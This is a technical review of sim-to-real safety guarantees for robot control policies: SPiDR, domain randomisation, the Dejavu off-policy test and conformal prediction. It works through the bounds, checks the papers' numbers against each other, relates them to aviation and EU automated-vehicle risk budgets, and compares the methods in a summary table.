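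2. Write g as a weighted sum of chosen functions, such as polynomials. Find the weights with a scenario program, an optimisation problem whose constraints come from the samples. It makes the largest value of g at the samples as small as possible, while keeping g at each sample at or above the measured difference plus a tolerance δ₁.
3. Add L·r + δ₂ to cover the states between samples. L is the sum of three Lipschitz constants, those of the model, the simulator's average and the fitted function, because all three can change on the way from a state to the nearest sample.
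4. Design a controller for the simple model that meets the specification under every disturbance between −g and g.

The tolerances account for the finite number of runs. If the variance of the next state is at most M, then by Chebyshev's inequality the average of N runs differs from the true mean by more than δ₁ with probability at most M/(Nδ₁²). The paper uses the same inequality, with twice the variance, for δ₂.

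The TurtleBot has three state variables: two position coordinates within a 4-metre square and its heading. With 441 inputs, a time step of 0.01 seconds, r = 0.017 and 1,000 runs per state and input, g was about 0.112 m for each position coordinate and 0.168 radians for the heading, at a stated confidence of 95.95%. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs from the same start. The second test used a pendulum in the PyBullet simulator. Its angle had to stay between 0 and 0.2 radians, and its speed within 0.5 radians per second. The older controller violated the speed limit. With the new one, the average of 1,000 trajectories stayed within both limits, at a stated confidence of 93.8%.

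Of the 0.112 m, the fitted function contributes 0.01 m and the Lipschitz correction 0.002 m. The remaining 0.1 m is statistical tolerance and matches two tolerances of 0.05 m. The paper gives the position tolerances as 0.01, but its confidence figures and gap functions are both consistent with 0.05. With 0.01, the overall confidence would be about 56%. Reducing the tolerances to a millimetre at the same confidence would take 2,500 times as many runs, because Chebyshev's bound depends on the square of the tolerance.

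A disturbance of 0.112 m per step is also very large for this robot, which moves at most 0.01 m per step. An opponent who could push it 11 times as far as it can drive would force it into an obstacle whatever the controller did. The pendulum has the same problem, because the allowed disturbance is about 0.12 radians per second per step and its motor can supply only 0.015. So the controllers that succeeded in simulation cannot have been designed against the printed functions at the printed time step. The paper omits the details of the design, which perhaps used a longer step or other values.

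The number of samples is also hard to reconcile with the computing time. Covering the TurtleBot's state space with balls of radius 0.017 takes at least 4.9 million states, or about 2 trillion simulated steps with all inputs and repetitions. Data collection took 8.7 hours on a desktop processor, which would mean nearly 70 million steps per second. Symmetry could remove most of this work, because the robot moves the same way wherever it stands on a flat floor. Only its heading needs sampling, and 185 headings would be enough, though a walking robot on uneven ground has no such symmetry.

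### What the gap function leaves open

A bound on the average next state does not limit how far individual runs stray from that average. A robot that swerves half a metre left or right with equal probability has an average error of zero, but in a narrow corridor it hits a wall every time. This kind of spread caused the 44 collisions. The larger g probably helped by making the new controller stay farther from obstacles, but the theorem does not cover that effect.

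Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge the limit and claim the guarantee only for the expected trajectory. Even this narrower claim seems to need further argument, because the average of a nonlinear function differs from the function's value at the average. If the robot's heading varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians, its average forward speed is 88% of its speed at the average heading, and g has no term for the 12% difference.

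The same 1,000 runs would support a stronger statement. Since the simple model is deterministic, the average size of the error over these runs estimates the Wasserstein-1 distance, which can then go into the margin and value bounds. The assumed variance, M = 0.007 m², is much less useful because Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance of a large deviation to 0.00005 only for deviations of 11.8 m or more, nearly three times the room's 4 m width.

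The second limit is that the theorem's confidence level applies to each pair of state and input separately, while the controller needs every constraint to hold at once. In the theorem, "for all" states and inputs stands outside the probability. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one pair and then takes the largest value over all pairs, which does not make the guarantee a joint one. With about 2 billion pairs of sampled states and inputs, a failure probability of 0.0028 for each allows about 6 million of them to be wrong.

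This appears to be repairable if the noise has light tails. Suppose they are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance 0.007 m². The average of 1,000 runs then differs from the true average by more than 0.05 m with a probability below 10⁻⁷⁵, so the estimates for all 2 billion pairs are almost certainly within 0.05 m at once, and about 160 runs per pair would have been enough. For the states between samples, the simplest approach is to assume that the simulator's true average is Lipschitz, which makes δ₂ unnecessary. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constants from data, but no finite sample can certify them, because the steepest slope between sampled states may miss a contact that lies between those states.

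Applying the method to a reduced-order model also requires choosing the pitch and pitch rate at which to start the full quadrotor simulator for a given position and velocity. Averaging over a chosen distribution of pitch and pitch rate brings back the problem of fixed weights, which made a steady wind undetectable. Sampling them as additional state variables is sound, but increases the coarse grid from 10,000 points to a million.

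### SPiDR: a penalty for disagreement

Domain randomisation needs no data from the full system. For each training run, the designer draws new values for the simulator's parameters, such as mass and friction, from a range. This tends to produce robust policies but does not guarantee safety. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty meant to provide that guarantee. The full system is hardware in two of its experiments and a different simulator in the others.

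They start from a bound on the expected discounted safety cost C of a policy:

C_real ≤ average over simulators of { C_sim + (γ·L_C/(1 − γ)) · average of W₁(P_sim, P_real) }.

The inner average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in that simulator. The bound is the earlier Wasserstein value bound, applied to costs instead of rewards. L_C is the Lipschitz constant of the expected future cost on the real system. The proof assumes that such a constant exists for every policy in every system, simulated or real. If the simulated cost plus the second term stays within the budget, so does the real cost.

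Computing the second term requires real data, so SPiDR replaces it with a proxy. At each training step, n simulators with different parameters each produce a next state from the current state and action. The proxy v is the variance of these n states, summed over the state variables, and training uses c + λv in place of the cost c. This assumes that the real system is most likely to behave unexpectedly where the simulators' predictions differ. On three simulated walking tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and training with up to 32 took only slightly longer than plain domain randomisation.

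The proof that λv is large enough also assumes that the state space is bounded, that the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the mixture of all simulators is at most some constant k for both the real system and each simulator, and that the simulators' predictions always have some minimum spread. The minimum is needed because the proxy is a squared distance, while the Wasserstein distance is not. When the spread becomes 10 times smaller, v becomes 100 times smaller, so if the spread could shrink to zero, no fixed λ would always make λv large enough.

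Together with Pinsker's inequality and the state space's diameter D, the bound k on the divergence already limits the Wasserstein-1 distance between any simulator and the real system to 2D·√(k/2). For positions in a 10-metre square and k = 0.005, the divergence that gentle flight produces in gusts of 0.1 m/s, this limit is 1.4 m per step. Disagreement among simulators can show where to put the penalty, but someone still has to supply k, which describes the real system.

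An example in the paper's appendix shows that the choice of λ determines whether training gives a safe policy. All the simulators are identical. One action leads to a rewarding but costly state with probability ½ + b, and another leads there with probability ½. In reality, both probabilities are higher by b. The budget equals the simulated cost of the first action, so ordinary training chooses that action and the policy exceeds the budget in reality. SPiDR's proxy is about ¼ for both actions, rather than zero, because each simulator's own randomness also counts towards the variance. The constraint then gives a safe policy only if λ = 4γb/(1 − γ). With a smaller λ, the policy still takes the first action some of the time, and with a larger λ, no policy satisfies the constraint. The right value depends on b, and the simulators contain no information about b.

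The hardware tests of SPiDR, with λ chosen empirically, used a fast remote-controlled car, with five trials of each policy, and the Unitree Go1 quadruped, with ten. SPiDR met the cost limit on both machines, while plain domain randomisation met it in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the hardware. The car often overshot its target when trained with plain randomisation, but the slower SPiDR policies did not. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without falling, whereas RAMU, a robust method run with its default settings, followed its commands in only 12% of trials. The Go1 result also held when the experimenters changed the learning algorithm. The trials show that the penalty is useful in practice, but ten runs of a policy without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

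### Simulators that leave out the same state

Disagreement between simulators reveals only the errors that differ between them. When all the simulators are versions of one reduced-order model, they omit the same variables and share the resulting error, so comparing them does not reveal it.

For the planar quadrotor the proxy can be worked out exactly. Let the mass vary evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 kg in the reduced model. In one step, the thrust changes the velocity by Δt·F/m in the direction set by the commanded pitch. The simulators disagree about the length of this change but not about its direction, so the total variance of the next velocity is

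(Δt·F)² · Var(1/m) ≈ 0.0034 (m/s)² at hover thrust,

The penalty does not depend on the pitch the policy commands, and neither does the tiny amount that the positions add to it. A sudden tilt therefore gets the same penalty as level hovering, although the reduced model is far less accurate when the tilt begins. The penalty discourages thrust instead of rapid changes of pitch. Adding more simulators of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of this uninformative variance.

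The theorem does not apply either. Without noise, the full vehicle's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the simulators' mixture is infinite. Gusts make it finite, but k must then be large enough to include the effect of the missing pitch.

The designer can make the variance reflect the omission by varying the omitted effect across the simulators. Suppose half of the simulators apply the new pitch command at once and the other half apply the previous command for one more step. For a change of 0.2 radians, the variance then rises from 0.0034 to about 0.0059, while in steady hover it stays the same. The penalty now applies where the reduced model is poor, but this works only for omissions the designer has thought of.

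In one of SPiDR's simulated tests, which comes close to the reduced-model case, the training simulator for a race car lacked some of the physics of the test simulator. SPiDR was the only method compared that met the cost limit. A likely explanation is that a cautious policy drives the car more slowly, which reduces most modelling errors, including those the ensemble cannot detect.

### Theories that place the real system among the simulators

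Most theory of domain randomisation avoids the problem of shared errors by assuming that one of the simulators is exactly right, although the designer does not know which. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) restates one such result, which Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues first proved in 2022. The result covers M candidate simulators, runs of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. If the candidates are clearly distinguishable, a policy trained on candidates drawn with equal probability loses at most a constant times M³·log(MH) compared with the best policy for the real system. Otherwise the bound is a constant times √(M³·H·log(MH)).

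The first bound grows only with the logarithm of H because the policy can use its whole history to identify which candidate it is in during the run, and it loses little after that. A policy that sees only the current state cannot identify the candidate this way. Both bounds are informative only for long runs. With 10 candidates and the unknown constants set to 1, they exceed the largest possible loss, H, until a run lasts about 11,700 steps, or nearly 10 minutes for the quadrotor.

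Offline domain randomisation uses recorded transitions from the real system to choose the range before training. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a version that fits a Gaussian distribution to the parameters, with mean μ and covariance Σ, by maximising

Σ log E[ P_ξ(s′ | s, a) ], summed over the recorded transitions,

where the average E is over parameters ξ drawn from the Gaussian. They prove that, as the data grow, μ converges in probability to the true parameters and Σ to zero. In other words, the randomisation disappears once the data have identified the system. A further Lipschitz condition on the log-likelihood makes the convergence almost sure.

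The proof assumes that the real system belongs to the family and that no other parameter distribution reproduces the real kernel. It also requires the transitions to be independent samples, and every distribution in the search range must give each recorded transition at least some minimum probability density. The theorem therefore excludes simulators without noise, because their transitions have no density. Consistency describes only the limit of unlimited data and does not determine how large the error is after a given number of transitions.

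If the assumptions do hold, much less data is needed than on a grid. Suppose that the quadrotor's mass is the only unknown and gusts of 0.1 m/s act at each step. After N recorded steps at constant thrust, the predicted change in vertical velocity is wrong by about 0.1/√N m/s. By the square-root bound from earlier, an error of at most 0.00014 m/s keeps the change in safety probability over a 200-step run to at most 0.01. Reaching that accuracy takes 500,000 steps, about seven hours of flight. With the cruder bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, it would take 37 days. Neither figure depends on the number of state variables, because only the mass has to be estimated.

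A reduced-order model violates the first assumption. Suppose the pitch lags its command, so that the recorded horizontal velocity changes are on average 60% of the predicted ones. Fitting the horizontal changes then gives a mass estimate of about 1.7 kg, while fitting the vertical changes gives the true 1 kg. Maximum likelihood converges to the parameter combination with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data, and more recordings only bring the estimate closer to that combination. The theorem implies that at least one assumption is probably false if the fitted Σ stops shrinking as data accumulate, but a Σ that shrinks to zero doesn't prove that the model is right.

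Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, identify the system during deployment instead. A neural network, the encoder, converts recent transitions into a short vector z that describes the environment, and the policy takes z as an additional input. If z* is the correct vector and e(N) the average distance between z* and the estimate after N real transitions, their bound on the expected cost is

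C_real ≤ d + L_c · e(N),

where d is the cost limit used in training and L_c is the Lipschitz constant of the expected cost with respect to z. To offset the second term, the policy begins cautiously. It judges each action by the average of its worst predicted outcomes only, and includes more of the better outcomes as the estimate of z improves. The system meets the cost limit if this caution saves at least L_c·e(N).

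The bound assumes that the real environment lies within the randomisation distribution and that the policy is safe in the simulated environments. Han and Feng calibrate e(N), L_c and the saving from caution in simulation, so the guarantee depends on the real system only through the assumption that it lies within the randomisation distribution. A further theorem states that some sufficient level of caution exists once enough transitions are available, but it does not cover the period before then, when z is least reliable.

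The experiments used generated environments, some of them outside the training range, and no hardware. The table gives the average cost at deployment for a navigation task and a task in which an automated car follows another vehicle.

| Method | Navigation (limit 10) | Driving (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 8.86 | 16.80 |
| SPiDR | 11.20 | 18.53 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.92 | 21.58 |

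SPiDR's excess in the navigation task is consistent with its theorem, which requires a sufficiently large λ. The new method succeeded outside the training range, which its own theorem does not cover. It earned a higher reward than SPiDR in both tasks, but a lower one than plain domain randomisation.

A fixed z can represent a heavier payload or a slippery floor, but it is a poor substitute for an omitted state such as pitch, which changes within a fraction of a second. Han and Feng mostly consider environments that stay the same during deployment and leave changing ones to future work. Their encoder also ignores the order of the transitions, so shuffling a recording does not change z. The pitch lag shows up in that order because the vehicle's present acceleration depends on earlier commands. An encoder that reads a short history in sequence could detect the lag, provided the training simulators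 include one.

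## What a safety certificate requires

A safety certificate gives an upper limit on the probability that a system leaves its safe set, together with the confidence in that limit and every assumption behind it. For a policy that learns on a reduced model and then runs on hardware, the bounds discussed so far would combine into

Pr_hardware(failure) ≤ p_R + d₁ + d₂.

Here p_R is the policy's failure probability in the reduced model, d₁ bounds the increase from the reduced model to a detailed simulator, and d₂ bounds the increase from that simulator to the machine. The total must be lower than the risk the operator accepts, so a certificate needs a numerical value for it. Rabiei and colleagues publish no such value for their quadrotor, and their bound was vacuous with the values worked out earlier.

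The constants must also hold for the physical machine. A tracking factor α measured in a simulator does not account for a worn motor. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, asks makers of large aeroplanes to justify every assumption, data source and technique in a probability analysis. It adds that a quantitative analysis alone is generally insufficient for the most serious failures.

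Constants usually hold only within some operating region, such as speeds below 3 m/s, and the system may leave that region. The coupling argument covers this case. As long as the two runs coincide, the full system leaves the region only when the reduced model does, so

Pr_F(failure) ≤ Pr_R(failure or leaving the region) + transfer term,

and the transfer term needs only the one-step errors inside the region. The designer can estimate the first probability by simulating the reduced model.

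Finally, if p_R, d₁ and d₂ each come from data at 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all three hold together is only 85%. Guaranteeing 95% joint confidence requires about 98.3% for each.

### An official risk budget in steps

A footnote in the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, gives a suitable figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. This is an indicative criterion for bringing such vehicles to market, derived from accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated parking but left this figure unchanged.

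Suppose that every departure from the safe set kills one person, that the policy never fails in the reduced model, and that the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. An hour then has 72,000 steps, and the bound Tε requires

ε ≤ 10⁻⁷/72,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹².

In gusts of 0.1 m/s, this corresponds to a velocity error of 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ m/s. Single-precision arithmetic can round a speed slightly above 1 m/s by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ m/s, so rounding alone could exceed this limit by a factor of 170,000. The bound that grows with the square root of the number of steps allows an error of 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s, which is 800 times smaller than the maximum rounding error. If only one departure in 100 were fatal, both limits would be 100 times larger, but rounding could still exceed them.

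Transfer error cannot take up the whole failure budget either, because brakes and sensors fail too. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aviation starts from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all aircraft systems and divides it among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. That leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition, the same order of magnitude the FAA gives for catastrophic failure conditions. With the same division, ε would have to be below 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

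An error tube works much better with small failure budgets. In the earlier example with Gaussian disturbances of 1 mm, a tube of about 4 centimetres was enough for a failure budget of 0.01 over 200 steps. To meet a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the tube must cover disturbances up to 7.1 standard deviations instead of 4.06, which widens it only to 7 centimetres. But this calculation assumes that the disturbances are Gaussian that far into the tails. Confirming the rate of such rare disturbances by observation alone would take about 2 × 10¹² steps, or 3,400 years of continuous operation.

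When deciding on approval under the European rules, authorities consider traffic scenarios, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests, the credibility of the simulation tools, and reports from vehicles in service. Approval does not depend on a single probability.

### Where the bounds lose accuracy

Some of the looseness comes from the proofs, and more careful proofs remove it. For example, the argument described earlier replaces the maximum one-step error with its average over the states the policy visits in the reduced model. If the error is 0.1 on loose gravel and zero elsewhere, and the policy spends one step in 10,000 on gravel, averaging lowers the transfer term over 200 steps from practically 1 to 200 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.002.

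Following one coupling through the run counts a vehicle only once if it leaves the safe set, whereas adding up failure probabilities over time steps counts it again for every step it spends outside.

The coupling bound also assumes that the run fails as soon as the two systems separate. This is the safety version of assuming worst-case rewards, and it ignores feedback, since a policy often recovers from a disturbance. Let q(s, t) be the probability that the reduced model, started in state s at step t, leaves the safe set by step T. The telescoping argument behind the simulation lemma gives

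Pr_F(failure) − Pr_R(failure) = Σ E[ E_F q(s′, t+1) − E_R q(s′, t+1) ],

where the sum runs over the steps before the full system first fails, and the outer average runs over its histories. Each term is at most ε times the range of q over the next states that either system can reach. Suppose that T = 200, ε = 0.001, and an error of one step can raise the failure probability by at most 0.02 because the policy nearly always recovers. The transfer term is then at most 200 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.004, compared with 0.18 from 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. The designer can estimate q by starting the reduced model off course, but also has to know how far off course a single error can put the full system.

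Without such knowledge, no proof can give a bound below 0.18, because the earlier robot that falls with probability ε per step and never gets up reaches that value. On another robot with the same ε, the error may only make a foot land a centimetre off, which does no harm. That robot is as safe as the reduced model, but a bound that uses only ε and T must be the same for both robots. A smaller bound for the safe robot requires further information, such as where the errors occur, how far they move the state, or whether the policy can recover from them.

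### Testing the finished policy

Once training has ended, the obvious alternative is to run the policy on the full system and count failures. Suppose that n independent runs, started under the conditions of deployment, all succeed. If the true failure probability is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the test rules out every p for which this is below 0.05, which leaves

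p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

| Failure-free runs | Upper limit on failure probability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 119 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

If one run fails, 100 runs support a limit of only 4.7%, and certifying 0.1% takes about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000.

Rabiei and colleagues observed no failures in 100 simulated runs for most of their gain settings. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate of such a setting is 2.95%. Confirming their tolerance of 2.5% would have taken 19 more runs without a failure at each setting. The 2.95% limit also holds only for a single setting chosen in advance. For 20 settings without failures, the limit that holds for all of them together at 95% confidence is 5.8% each. Every test flight began at least a metre from the boundary, so the results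 do not extend to flights that start closer.

For a simulator, closing these gaps takes little computation. Three thousand runs of 200 steps take 600,000 simulated steps, and they would certify a bound of 0.1% where the cascade theorem gives a vacuous one. A kernel-distance bound is therefore useful mainly when the policy will still change or when a failed test could destroy the machine or hurt someone.

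On hardware, 3,000 ten-second flights take just over eight hours of flight time, which is feasible for a small quadrotor. Showing a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 30 million failure-free hours. A thousand vehicles running day and night would need 3.4 years to log those hours, and any change to the policy would restart the count.

### Testing a policy before it runs

Testing a policy's safety on hardware exposes the machine to a policy that may be unsafe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that does not require such a test. It needs a baseline policy that already operates safely on the deployed system. A simulator produces a candidate policy, and Dejavu uses only the baseline's recorded runs to decide whether the candidate may replace the baseline.

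Importance weights make this possible. If the baseline chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s) and the candidate with probability π̃(a | s), the weight of a run up to step t is the product of the ratios

ρ(t) = Π π̃(a(i) | s(i))/π(a(i) | s(i)), for i = 0, …, t.

Multiplying each recorded safety cost c(t) by ρ(t) and averaging over the baseline's runs gives the candidate's expected cost. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Both policies run on the same machine, so the transition probabilities cancel and need not be known. The cancellation also holds when the state omits variables such as pitch, provided that both policies use only the recorded variables, and kernel distances lack this advantage.

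However, the weights vary more widely as runs get longer. Suppose the baseline brakes with probability 0.5 at each step and the candidate with probability 0.6. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by 4% per step, to about 50 after 100 steps and about 10¹⁷ after 1,000. The baseline must also choose its actions at random, because a deterministic baseline provides no information about actions it never takes.

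#### The anytime-valid bound

Engineers would like to check the evidence after each batch of runs and stop when it is sufficient. An ordinary confidence limit does not allow this, because every additional look is another chance of a false pass. Dejavu uses a betting scheme instead. Let Y(n) be the weighted cost of run n, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the cost limit on the same scale. A fictitious gambler starts with a capital of K(0) = 1 and bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit:

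K(n) = K(n−1) · (1 + λ(n) · (m − Y(n))).

The stake λ(n) depends only on earlier runs and is small enough that the capital never becomes negative. If the candidate's true mean cost is m or higher, the capital does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The candidate passes when the capital reaches 1/α.

The certificate assumes that costs and weights have known upper limits, that nobody trains or chooses the candidate using data from the current baseline, and that the runs are independent, with fixed starting conditions and fixed dynamics. Tangri and Calliess name the assumption of fixed dynamics as a limitation, since real machines wear.

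#### The lifetime budget

A deployed system may go through many updates. If each test could wrongly pass a candidate with probability 5%, the union bound on the chance of any wrong pass would reach 100% after 20 tests. Dejavu sets a lifetime budget α and releases it in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. Tests that follow a refusal reuse the recorded runs and draw on a reserve set aside beforehand. When a candidate passes, the level used to test it carries over to the next test. This is valid because only the first wrong decision counts in the proof, and a test that passes a safe candidate uses up none of the budget. If every candidate passes, the level therefore approaches about 0.65α instead of zero.

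The resulting theorem bounds the probability of *ever* deploying a policy above the cost limit by α plus the probability that the initial policy was unsafe. In the experiments, this bound was 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.1.

The simulator's accuracy does not appear in this guarantee. It affects only how many candidates pass and how much data they need. Tangri and Calliess use the simulation lemma to bound the slack, the amount by which a candidate's expected cost lies below the limit. For costs of at most 1 per step and identical starting conditions,

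slack ≥ (real limit − simulated limit) − costs after the recorded horizon − γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the average one-step error in total variation over the states that the candidate visits in the simulator. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0005, the last term is 4.95, which is almost the whole limit of 5 in one of the benchmarks. A poor simulator can therefore leave Dejavu with no candidate that passes, but it does not make an unsafe candidate more likely to pass.

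#### The three benchmarks

In each case, the deployed system was a second simulator whose parameters made the training simulator too optimistic. Tangri and Calliess trained each method 20 times with different random seeds.

| | HalfCheetahVelocity | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 per step for | running faster than 3.21 m/s | being in a hazard or by a wall | standing on an icy tile |
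| Limit on expected discounted cost | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Main change in the deployed system | actuators 10–30% stronger | the same, plus a delay of one step | moves succeed with probability 0.3–0.4 instead of 0.5 |
| Mean number of steps recorded | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
| Mean share of weight kept after clipping | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The delay in PointGoal makes it a small case of reduced-order training, because the training simulator omits the previous action from the state.

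Dejavu stayed within its lifetime guarantee in all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older test called high-confidence policy improvement was also safe, but its policies barely improved. Constrained policy optimisation, which learns directly on the deployed system, earned the most reward but frequently exceeded the cost limits. SPiDR was safe and recorded no data for training, but Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty weight by trying several values on the deployed system.

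Twenty seeds are too few to confirm the guarantee independently. Even if none had produced an unsafe deployment, the true rate could be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence, above the promised 10%.

Certification requires a lot of data. With the settings for HalfCheetahVelocity, even a candidate that never incurs a cost needs about 430 runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test. A candidate with an expected cost of 3, where 5 is permitted, needs at least 1,060 runs on average, which is more than the 1,024 that a single test may add. At the quadrotor's 0.05 seconds per step, the 9.57 million steps would take 133 hours.

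The guarantee that transfers is also weaker than a safety certificate as defined above. It limits only the *expected discounted cost*, so a runner that speeds for the first five steps of every run still meets the limit, with a cost of 4.9.

#### What clipping does to the guarantee

The betting scheme needs costs with a known upper limit, but each weight is a product of ratios and can be arbitrarily large. Dejavu therefore caps the weights, at e ≈ 2.72 in the experiments. The theorem assumes that no weight reaches the cap. If one does, the estimate omits some of the candidate's cost, and an unsafe policy may pass.

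Since the unclipped weights average exactly 1, the average after clipping shows how much weight is missing. Tangri and Calliess prove that the hidden cost is at most

Σ γᵗ · (1 − share kept at step t),

for costs of at most 1 per step. The shares in the table are below 1, so clipping did occur, and the theorem does not strictly cover any of the three experiments. If the mean share applied at every step, up to 20 units of cost could be hidden in HalfCheetahVelocity, against a limit of 5. The figures would be 8 against 8 in PointGoal and 1.3 against 1.4 in IcyLake. The true values are probably smaller, because less weight is lost early in a run, when costs count most. The separate measurements of the deployed policies' costs also suggest that little harm resulted. But those measurements come from running the policies, which the test is supposed to make unnecessary.

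Clipping each step's ratio separately would be worse. If every ratio is cut off at 1, the estimate cannot exceed the baseline's own cost, so the test cannot detect any cost the candidate adds.

Weighting the safe steps instead of the unsafe ones appears to be a simple fix. The candidate's cost equals the largest possible cost minus the part it avoids. Clipping can only make the avoided part look smaller, so the estimated cost errs on the side of caution, and the statistic's range is as wide as before. The estimate is noisier, though, because the weights now matter even in runs without any violation. Candidates would also have to stay closer to the baseline, because each unit of missing weight now counts as cost.

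The printed test needs one more correction for IcyLake. It adds an allowance for costs after the recorded horizon, which is 36.6 with 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, so no candidate could pass a limit of 1.4. The episodes last 100 steps, so the experiment presumably counted later costs as zero.

### Conformal prediction when the system changes

Conformal prediction uses past runs to set a limit for the next one without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose we score each run by the furthest point to the right that the quadrotor reaches, and record the highest score from 199 runs of a fixed policy in the detailed simulator. A further simulated run is equally likely to take any rank among the 200, so it exceeds this record with probability at most 1/200, or 0.5%. In general, a new run exceeds the k-th smallest of n scores with probability at most 1 − k/(n + 1). The runs must be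 exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Hardware runs are not exchangeable with simulated ones. If the distribution of the score on hardware is within η of the simulated one in total variation, then

Pr_hardware(score above the k-th smallest) ≤ 1 − k/(n + 1) + η,

because no event can differ in probability by more than η. With η = 0.005, the record from 199 simulated runs holds on hardware with probability at least 99%. If that record lies inside the safe set, the next hardware run stays safe with at least the same probability.

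This η can be much smaller than the distance between whole trajectories because it depends on only one number per run. A quadrotor that performs its manoeuvre one step late may reach almost the same furthest point, even though the total variation distance between the velocity sequences is 0.993. The same limit also applies with a margin r added to the record if, under some coupling, the hardware score exceeds the simulated score by more than r with probability at most η.

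Simulated runs alone are not enough to estimate η, and hardware runs good enough to estimate it could be used for calibration directly, which would make η zero. Another version of the method gives each calibration run a weight based on how common its starting conditions are on hardware compared with simulation. If 10% of simulated runs and 30% of real runs start in wind, each windy simulated run gets a weight of 3 and each calm one a weight of about 0.78. This corrects for different starting conditions, but it requires the dynamics after the start to be the same in simulation and on hardware, and a reduced-order model's dynamics are different.

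The 0.5% is also an average over all possible sets of 199 runs. In 5% of these sets, the record is so low that more than 1.5% of new simulated runs exceed it. A certificate at 95% confidence must therefore state 1.5% plus η. The 1.5% is the same limit that 199 failure-free runs give in a direct test.

### The methods compared

The table lists what each type of method assumes and certifies. In the last column, "yes" means the published value is better than what is known without the method.

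| Method | Assumed | Measured or computed | Certified | Non-vacuous value published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel distance with a tracking controller (Rabiei and colleagues) | Cascade structure; limits on tracking error, reference changes and kernel smoothness | No constants reported | Probability of staying safe for T steps | No |
| Approximate similarity relation (Haesaert and colleagues) | Known equations and noise for both systems | Output error and probability of exceeding it | Probability of meeting the specification | Yes: 68.4% for a simulated office |
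| Error tube (FaSTrack) | Known equations; bounded wind | Worst-case tracking error | Largest distance from the reduced model | Yes: 0.9 m for a simulated quadrotor |
| Simulation-gap function (Sangeerth and colleagues) | Lipschitz constants and variance | Errors at sampled states in a simulator | Average trajectory in the simulator | Yes, at 95.95% confidence, but the proof covers each state and input separately |
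| Penalty for disagreement (SPiDR) | Limits on divergence and smoothness | Spread of simulator predictions | Expected cost, if the penalty weight is large enough | No: experimenters tuned the weight |
| Test of the finished policy | Independent runs under deployment conditions | Number of failures | Failure probability of that policy | Yes: 100 failure-free runs by Rabiei and colleagues imply at most 2.95% for one setting in their simulator |
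| Dejavu (Tangri and Calliess) | Safe baseline; bounded weights; fixed dynamics | The baseline's runs on the deployed system | Expected cost of every policy ever deployed | Yes, at 90% confidence, but clipping broke an assumption |
| Conformal prediction with a shift | Exchangeable calibration runs; a known limit η | Scores of simulated runs | Score of the next run | The 99% above is a worked example with an assumed η |
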